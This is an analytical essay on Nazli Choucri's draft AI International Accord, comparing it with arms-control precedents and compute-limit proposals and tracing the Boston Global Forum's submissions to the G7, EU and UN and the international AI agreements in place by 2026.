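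In 2021 Choucri asked which earlier agreement would be the best precedent for AI: "Is it nuclear power? Is it climate change?" She did not answer the question then, or when she repeated it in her later extracts. She came closest when she remarked that countries have been especially good at agreeing on standards, quality controls and certification.

These precedents would produce very different accords. International inspectors check civil nuclear plants and account for the material in them. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, each country sets its own target, reports its progress, and faces no penalty for missing the target. Choucri's draft is much closer to the Paris Agreement because it relies on national implementation and favors consensus. That approach suits a harm like climate change, which builds up gradually and which each country can reduce a little by cutting its emissions,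 even if others do not. If one reckless AI project could cause a catastrophe, the nuclear precedent fits better.

### Does AI offer what arms control needs?

Arms control works only if governments know who the relevant parties are, have something to count, and can check on one another without giving away too much. Several researchers have recently asked whether AI meets these conditions, and many doubt that it does. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and the research organisation RAND, considers AI that could match people at most valuable work. Its editors say the contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control is ill-suited to such systems.

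Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make the most detailed case that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses look almost identical and are also spread throughout the economy. Nuclear technology is confined to a small part of the economy, and its plants are visible. To check a limit on military AI, inspectors would have to look inside a great many systems, most of them civilian. An inspection deep enough to catch cheating would also expose trade secrets and military weaknesses that a rival could exploit, so governments would refuse inspections or hide military projects inside civilian ones.

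This is a strong objection to the 2018 proposals, which depend on telling AI weapons apart from peaceful AI. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to make the two distinguishable. Its members would give military systems distinct hardware, watermarks or safety protocols that outsiders could recognise. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from profitable markets.

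Like Choucri, they think an agreement needs the companies as well as the states, and they are more realistic about what the companies would want in return. But a state that meant to cheat would leave the marker off, and finding the unmarked system would take the same intrusive inspections as before. A cartel would also let big technology companies write rules for everyone else, the unaccountable power Choucri complains of in her account of the co-evolution dilemma.

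Another approach is to restrict AI systems regardless of their purpose. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose limiting how much computing anyone may use to train a model in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely.

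The agreement measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Training above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and be monitored, and below 10²² there would be no restriction. Scher and colleagues note that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the proposed maximum.

Inspectors would count chips because they can't count operations directly. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. Governments would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones using sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. A council, with only the United States and China as members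 at first, would run the agreement. Countries could impose sanctions for violations and, as a last resort, disrupt the offending project.

Even so, a fixed limit would soon weaken. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need permission. They therefore want to ban some AI research as well. A research ban is harder to check, because research can happen on a whiteboard. They would rely on intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with the researchers, who number perhaps tens of thousands.

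The proposal shows that inspectors could count AI chips, a possibility Vaynman and Volpe underrate. But it doesn't remove their other objection, because inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips, and Scher and colleagues admit that sensitive information might leak. Scher and colleagues think governments would accept this risk if they understood that superintelligence could kill everyone. So the two sides differ less about technology than about how frightened governments would have to be before they let a rival's inspectors in, and according to the proposal, governments are not yet frightened enough.

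Choucri's draft has no verification scheme of this kind. It sets no limit on training, doesn't mention chips and provides for no cross-border inspections. National authorities would carry out every measure, so the United States and China would each vouch for their own compliance. The Budapest Convention can rely on something close to this because its members mainly promise to pass laws, which anyone can read, and a committee of the parties reviews whether they have done so. The same method would work for much of Choucri's draft, such as a duty to require independent audits, but it would not reveal a secret training run.

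Counting chips can't show whether a bank's software treats loan applicants fairly. Choucri wants an accord that covers both fairness and loss of control, and each would probably need a different kind of checking.

Norms could help limit dangerous AI. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, credits the nuclear non-proliferation treaty with attaching a stigma to governments that seek the bomb outside it, and thinks a treaty might attach a similar stigma to the most dangerous kinds of AI. But stigma is only one of several safeguards against the spread of nuclear weapons, which are also hard to copy, unlike many AI systems. The non-proliferation treaty took about 25 years to negotiate and bring into force.

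McNamara suggests that one power, perhaps the EU, could begin with a voluntary step and press others to match it. Scher and colleagues also propose reaching their full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Choucri's principles and audits would fit into an early stage of such a plan, but her draft has no later stage at which inspections would begin.

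## Who was asked to adopt the accord, and what have they done?

There is no sign that any government has adopted the accord or begun to negotiate it. Since 2016 the Boston Global Forum has taken its proposals on cyberspace and AI to the G7, the European Union and the United Nations. Officials have accepted its documents, spoken at its events and received its awards. Some governments have announced similar policies, but most of the similarities come from sources older than the Forum.

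### The G7, 2016 to 2019

The first submission came five years before the accord and concerned cybersecurity. In *Securing Cyberspace and the G7 Agenda*, Savage, Dukakis and colleagues (2016) asked the G7 leaders who were about to meet at Ise-Shima, Japan, to promote norms for states, such as not stealing trade secrets through computer networks or damaging one another's critical infrastructure. Most of the norms came from the G20 and a UN group of government experts. A few came from the Forum's own ethics code, including one against using cyberspace to wrongly damage anyone's reputation.

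Choucri is not among the G7 paper's seven authors. She co-wrote *Ethics Code of Conduct for Cyber Peace and Security (ECCC) version 2.0* with Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues, but the G7 paper cites version 1.0, so any contribution she made to the submission was indirect.

At the summit, the leaders declared that international law applies in cyberspace, condemned the theft of trade secrets and set up a working group. Maness, Reveron and two colleagues write in *Creating a Safe and Prosperous Cyberspace* that the governments "considered" the Boston Global Forum's norms, but all four writers had worked on the Forum's submission. In *G7 leaders approve historic cybersecurity agreement* (2016), the Forum describes itself as one of a number of organisations that sent recommendations.

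The commitment on trade secrets isn't evidence of influence, because the G7 countries had agreed to it in nearly the same words at the G20 six months earlier. The rule about reputations was the Forum's own, so its adoption would be better evidence, but it is not among the thirteen commitments that Maness and colleagues list. In version 2.0 of the code, Dukakis and colleagues credit four norms to the G7. One encourages states to join the Budapest Convention, which Choucri later used as a model for the accord.

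Choucri was directly involved in the next two submissions. On 25 April 2018, according to Boston Global Forum's *AIWS Standards and Practice Committee*, Dukakis handed Canada's consul general, David Alward, the report that proposed an AI Peace Treaty. Choucri had contributed to the report. Canada hosted that year's G7 summit six weeks later, and the leaders issued the *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

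In its twelve commitments, the leaders promised to encourage investment, training, the commercial use of AI and voluntary codes of conduct, but didn't mention weapons or a treaty. They also listed forced disclosure of source code as an unfair trade practice, which could make it harder to impose the independent audits Choucri later asked for.

The Charlevoix statement shares some vocabulary with the Forum, such as "human-centric" and "multi-stakeholder". The leaders took both terms from a declaration their ministers had made in Turin in 2017. The leaders had first discussed AI in May 2017 (Byrd 2020, *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report*), six months before the Forum's partner institute established the AI World Society.

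In April 2019 the French consul general in Boston, Arnaud Mentre, received a third document, which Choucri wrote with nine co-authors. Boston Global Forum's *AIWS-G7 Summit Initiative submitted to the French Government* (2019) lists its three parts as AI-Government, AI-Citizen and an index for rating governments. At Biarritz that August, the G7 leaders instead promised to keep exploring ways to share research and good practice on AI and to bring international initiatives together.

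Byrd and the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto later gave every member full marks for keeping this promise. A country needed to do only three of four things: study AI, share the results, share good practice, or help develop international good practice. Full marks were easy to earn because the commitment required so little, and much of Choucri's accord has the same weakness. France and Canada went further by launching a Global Partnership on AI, which brought policymakers together with experts from industry and universities.

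### The European Union and the UN, 2020 and 2021

The Boston Global Forum's best-known supporter is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. She accepted an award from the Forum and the Michael Dukakis Institute on 12 December 2020. In *Speech by President von der Leyen* (2020), she proposed that the EU and the United States start work on a "Transatlantic AI Agreement". The Forum later cited the speech as part of the steady progress since Dukakis's 2018 call for an accord.

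The European Commission's *A new EU-US agenda for global change* (2020) had made the same proposal ten days earlier in almost identical wording, so von der Leyen was repeating existing policy to a sympathetic audience. It was also a different kind of agreement from Choucri's accord, because the EU and the United States would settle it between themselves as a blueprint for others.

The Boston Global Forum launched its initiative the next month and held a first panel on 19 February 2021. Choucri spoke there about governments' limited control over AI and the difficulty of regulating it without discouraging innovation. In *World Leaders and Distinguished Thinkers at the first AI International Accord Panel* (2021), the Forum called itself the first organisation to draw up a framework for an international agreement on AI.

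This claim is doubtful. Choucri did not present version 1.0 of the framework until two months later. The Council of Europe had set up a committee in 2019 to study a legal framework for AI, and the committee adopted a feasibility study in December 2020. In its launch announcement, Boston Global Forum acknowledged "thoughtful proposals and standards" from the UN, the OECD, the EU and the African Union, and said it planned to build on them. The Forum may have a narrower claim to being early in publishing a complete outline for a worldwide accord with companies and citizens as participants.

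Zlatko Lagumdžija, a former prime minister of Bosnia and Herzegovina, soon took the idea to another organisation. He had already spoken at the February panel, so his support was not independent. In Carnegie Council's *ICGAI* (2021), he describes the Social Contract as leading to an accord and then, he hopes, to an "International Artificial Intelligence Agency".

The roundtable on 28 April had the most official-looking speaker list. Michael Dukakis Institute's *World Leader in AIWS Award and AI International Accord Roundtable* (2021) names the EU's ambassador to the United States, a UNESCO director, an adviser at the European Commission, and Raghavan, who chaired India's National Security Advisory Board. The ambassador, Stavros Lambrinidis, also received an award that morning.

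The UN had a smaller role than the title "United Nations Centennial Roundtable" suggests. United Nations Academic Impact, which organised the roundtable, is an outreach programme for universities and cannot commit member states to anything. It had published Choucri in 2020 in a series that invited academics and other leading figures to imagine the UN's next 25 years. The roundtable's speakers, especially Raghavan and Nemitz, gave her useful criticism, but none had a mandate to negotiate.

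### Choucri's advice and the Forum's timetable

The Forum held a symposium on 12 December 2021 about a declaration of action for the accord. Boston Global Forum's *Professor Nazli Choucri speaks about the Declaration of Action* (2022) quotes Choucri's remarks at length. She saw that the campaign lacked a concrete goal and suggested one that anyone could check: somebody should nominate an international team to negotiate an accord or treaty. The organisers would first settle the fundamental issues, and lawyers would then work on the structure before drafting the details.

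She also recommended concentrating on a group of important developed and developing countries. If these were "really convinced", they could do the wider political work themselves. This is sensible advice for a think tank, which can't offer other governments trade, aid or security in return for their signatures. These countries would then use the UN's Summit of the Future, originally planned for 2023, to get a decision to work towards an accord, or at least to investigate one.

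The Forum's next plan took a different approach. In its April 2023 framework for governing AI assistants, which includes a section adapted from Choucri's chapter, Boston Global Forum set dates for approaching governments and other bodies:

- the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy on 2 May;
- Japan in May and June;
- the European Union in July;
- India in September;
- the Vatican in October.

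Conversations with the United States were already under way, and the Forum wanted Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft to join by September. A web version of the plan (Boston Global Forum, 2023) added a late October date for the United States. Neither version mentions a negotiating team.

At least one meeting took place on schedule. Boston Global Forum's *BGF leaders meet and discuss with Amandeep Gill at the United Nations* (2023) reports that a delegation presented the framework to the envoy on 2 May. The Forum says its ideas "deeply resonate" with the Global Digital Compact, a set of common principles that the UN was preparing for the Summit of the Future. This is the Forum's description, not Gill's, and the Forum mistakenly calls him the Secretary-General in one place. Gill was already working on the compact for adoption in 2024, according to UN News' *‘Getting our act together’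 on AI, and ensuring nobody’s left behind* (2023).

The Forum also reached an audience in India, though not necessarily the government. Its chief executive, Nguyen Anh Tuan, gave a keynote speech and presented a report in Jaipur in July 2023 at a summit of the C20, the civil society group attached to the G20, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Israel launches national AI program to transform government services*. Another report, the Boston Global Forum's *BGF Special Report Riga Conference 2023* (2023), presented the plan for carrying out the framework to a conference in Latvia.

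Boston Global Forum's *From the BGF Framework for AI Global Governance* (2023) thanks several Japanese ministers for taking part in the Forum's April conference, before the timetable began. The same article notes that the White House announced new measures on responsible AI a week after the Forum launched its framework. A week is very little time to influence government policy. There is clearer evidence that the Forum borrowed from the White House, since its framework summarises the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House published in October 2022.

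### A worldwide accord or an alliance of democracies?

Choucri's 2021 draft is for the whole world and doesn't require members to be democracies. The Social Contract, however, relies on an alliance of democracies. The Forum included both ideas when it launched the accord in January 2021, calling for a worldwide agreement and a "Democratic Alliance on Digital Governance" to support it.

The organisers had asked Raghavan to explain how to win the support of democratic governments, but he used his time to argue against limiting the accord to them. He said that AI crosses borders, so countries left outside would have no incentive to avoid using it to harm others. He argued that membership should depend on willingness to follow the rules, and gave the example of Vietnam, which others don't call a democracy but which, in his view, abides by international law.

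By 2023 the Boston Global Forum had moved in the opposite direction. Its framework presents the Forum as an "apolitical venue for the world's major democracies" and their cooperation as an antidote to authoritarian power. It also aims to keep AI technology from authoritarian governments that would misuse it. China would be unlikely to join an accord with that purpose. The framework's principles come from Choucri, but the Forum credits her only with the section it adapted, so the membership policy may not be hers. Her 2021 advice to include developing countries in the core group is closer to Raghavan's view.

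There are good arguments for starting with democracies. They are more likely to agree on privacy and free expression, and a smaller group can agree faster. If the United States joined, they would also control most of the world's largest AI computers. But their accord would be less effective against dangers that need China's cooperation than against harms its members could already regulate at home. China might sign a worldwide accord only if it left words such as "misinformation" and "human rights" open to very different readings. Choucri's mixed core group is a reasonable compromise, but she doesn't name the countries or say what they must agree on first.

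The Forum and its partner institute have since given the United States a special role. The Boston Global Forum's *America at 250* (2026) describes a May conference at Harvard on America's capacity to design "a trusted AI order that the world chooses to join". The Michael Dukakis Institute's *From Ankara to Boston* (July 2026) defends Washington's power to decide which allies may use the most advanced American models. It argues that "a technology this dangerous must have a gatekeeper" and that America is the best one available because of its constitution, courts and elections.

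The institute does not name Choucri in this article, and she may not agree with it. Its argument is hard to reconcile with her draft, in which governments, companies and citizens share responsibility. Elections may restrain an American president, but people in Kenya or Brazil can't vote in them. The gatekeeper would have power over those people without answering to them, which is much the same defect that Choucri finds in the technology companies.

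### International agreements by late 2026

The Council of Europe has produced the closest thing to a binding accord. It opened a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day. Countries outside Europe can join. The treaty takes effect three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council. Parties must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty is weakest on the companies that worry Choucri most, because each party chooses how to deal with the private sector. It does not cover national defence. Like Choucri's draft, it relies on national authorities.

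The UN has taken a broader and softer approach. Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact at the Summit of the Future, held in 2024, a year later than Choucri had expected. The compact led to two new bodies, which *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes for the Brookings Institution. Andrew Wyckoff, a co-author, spoke at the Forum's February 2021 panel. Choucri had picked a useful summit, but governments decided there to talk about AI governance rather than negotiate an accord.

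The first body is a scientific panel of 40 members from every UN region. It presented its first report in July 2026. Its chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 member states could take part, along with companies, researchers and civil society. Its next session is in New York in May 2027, and it has no mandate to meet after that.

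The consultations before Geneva drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments put capacity-building first (help for countries that lack computers and expertise), while most other groups put safety first. This split shows a difficulty with Choucri's multi-stakeholder method, since including more kinds of participant can reveal what people want but can also add disagreements that a conference of governments would not have had.

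The United States sent only working-level officials to Geneva, where their speaker emphasised economic growth and the adoption of AI. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets companies voluntarily give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals.

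China presents itself as a supporter of multilateral cooperation. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries had signed the founding agreement by July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants in a Brookings discussion noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and described it as closer to a public relations exercise than a set of clear commitments.

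Several parts of Choucri's draft therefore have counterparts, though usually with less power than she wanted. Their existence doesn't show that anyone copied her.

| Element of the draft | Closest counterpart by August 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific committee that reviews innovations and issues directives | UN scientific panel | Assesses evidence but doesn't approve systems or issue directives |
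| Governments, companies and civil society at one table | UN Global Dialogue | Discussion without binding decisions |
| International legal foundations for AI | Council of Europe convention | Each party decides how to treat private companies |
| Monitoring of companies | G7's Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies volunteer information about themselves |
| Common technical standards | European standards supporting the EU's AI Act | Written for one region's law |
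| Global authority to enforce the accord | None | |

### Did countries miss their chance?

Choucri's strongest argument for acting in 2021 was that governments should negotiate before their positions on AI hardened into "lines in the sand". She wrote that governments usually respond to new dangers long after the fact, but that the "lines of political contention" over AI were not yet clear. She repeated this argument unchanged in her later extracts.

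Choucri was right about the direction of events. The American and Chinese groups now compete for members, and several people at the Brookings discussion feared that the two groups would deepen a two-sided view of AI governance. Participants also doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues.

An accord was not necessarily achievable in 2021, because many of the divisions already existed. In the same 2020 paper that proposed the transatlantic agreement, European Commission officials wrote of "rival systems of digital governance" and called China a systemic rival. The Forum was planning a democratic alliance when Choucri told its February panel that the divisions were still fluid. Governments also had less reason to accept limits then, because they had seen much less of what AI could do. According to the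 UN's scientific panel, policymakers need evidence, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act.

The Law of the Sea partly supports Choucri's proposal. *Paul Nemitz speech at the AI International Accord Roundtable* says that states agreed on binding rules for the oceans because deep-sea mining and similar activities were only beginning, and everyone could see that common rules would prevent later conflicts. But the negotiations lasted from 1973 to 1982, the convention took effect only in 1994, and the United States has never ratified it. An AI accord that took as long would come into force long after the systems that prompted it had appeared.

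Positions have also hardened less on some subjects than on others. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds that Chinese guidance and a bipartisan American draft bill point to similar thresholds for the most powerful systems. These are around 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, at least a hundred times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose. The strongest point of agreement is that developers should test such systems before deploying them. The centre cites a proposal to use the threshold as an international reference point, provided that governments review it as algorithms improve and apply it only to the gravest risks.

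Such an agreement would leave out most of Choucri's draft, including education, data rights and misinformation. It would also need provisions for thresholds and inspections, which her draft lacks. But the United States and China may find it easier to discuss now than in 2021, because they have seen more of the danger and would not have to agree on how to govern everything else.
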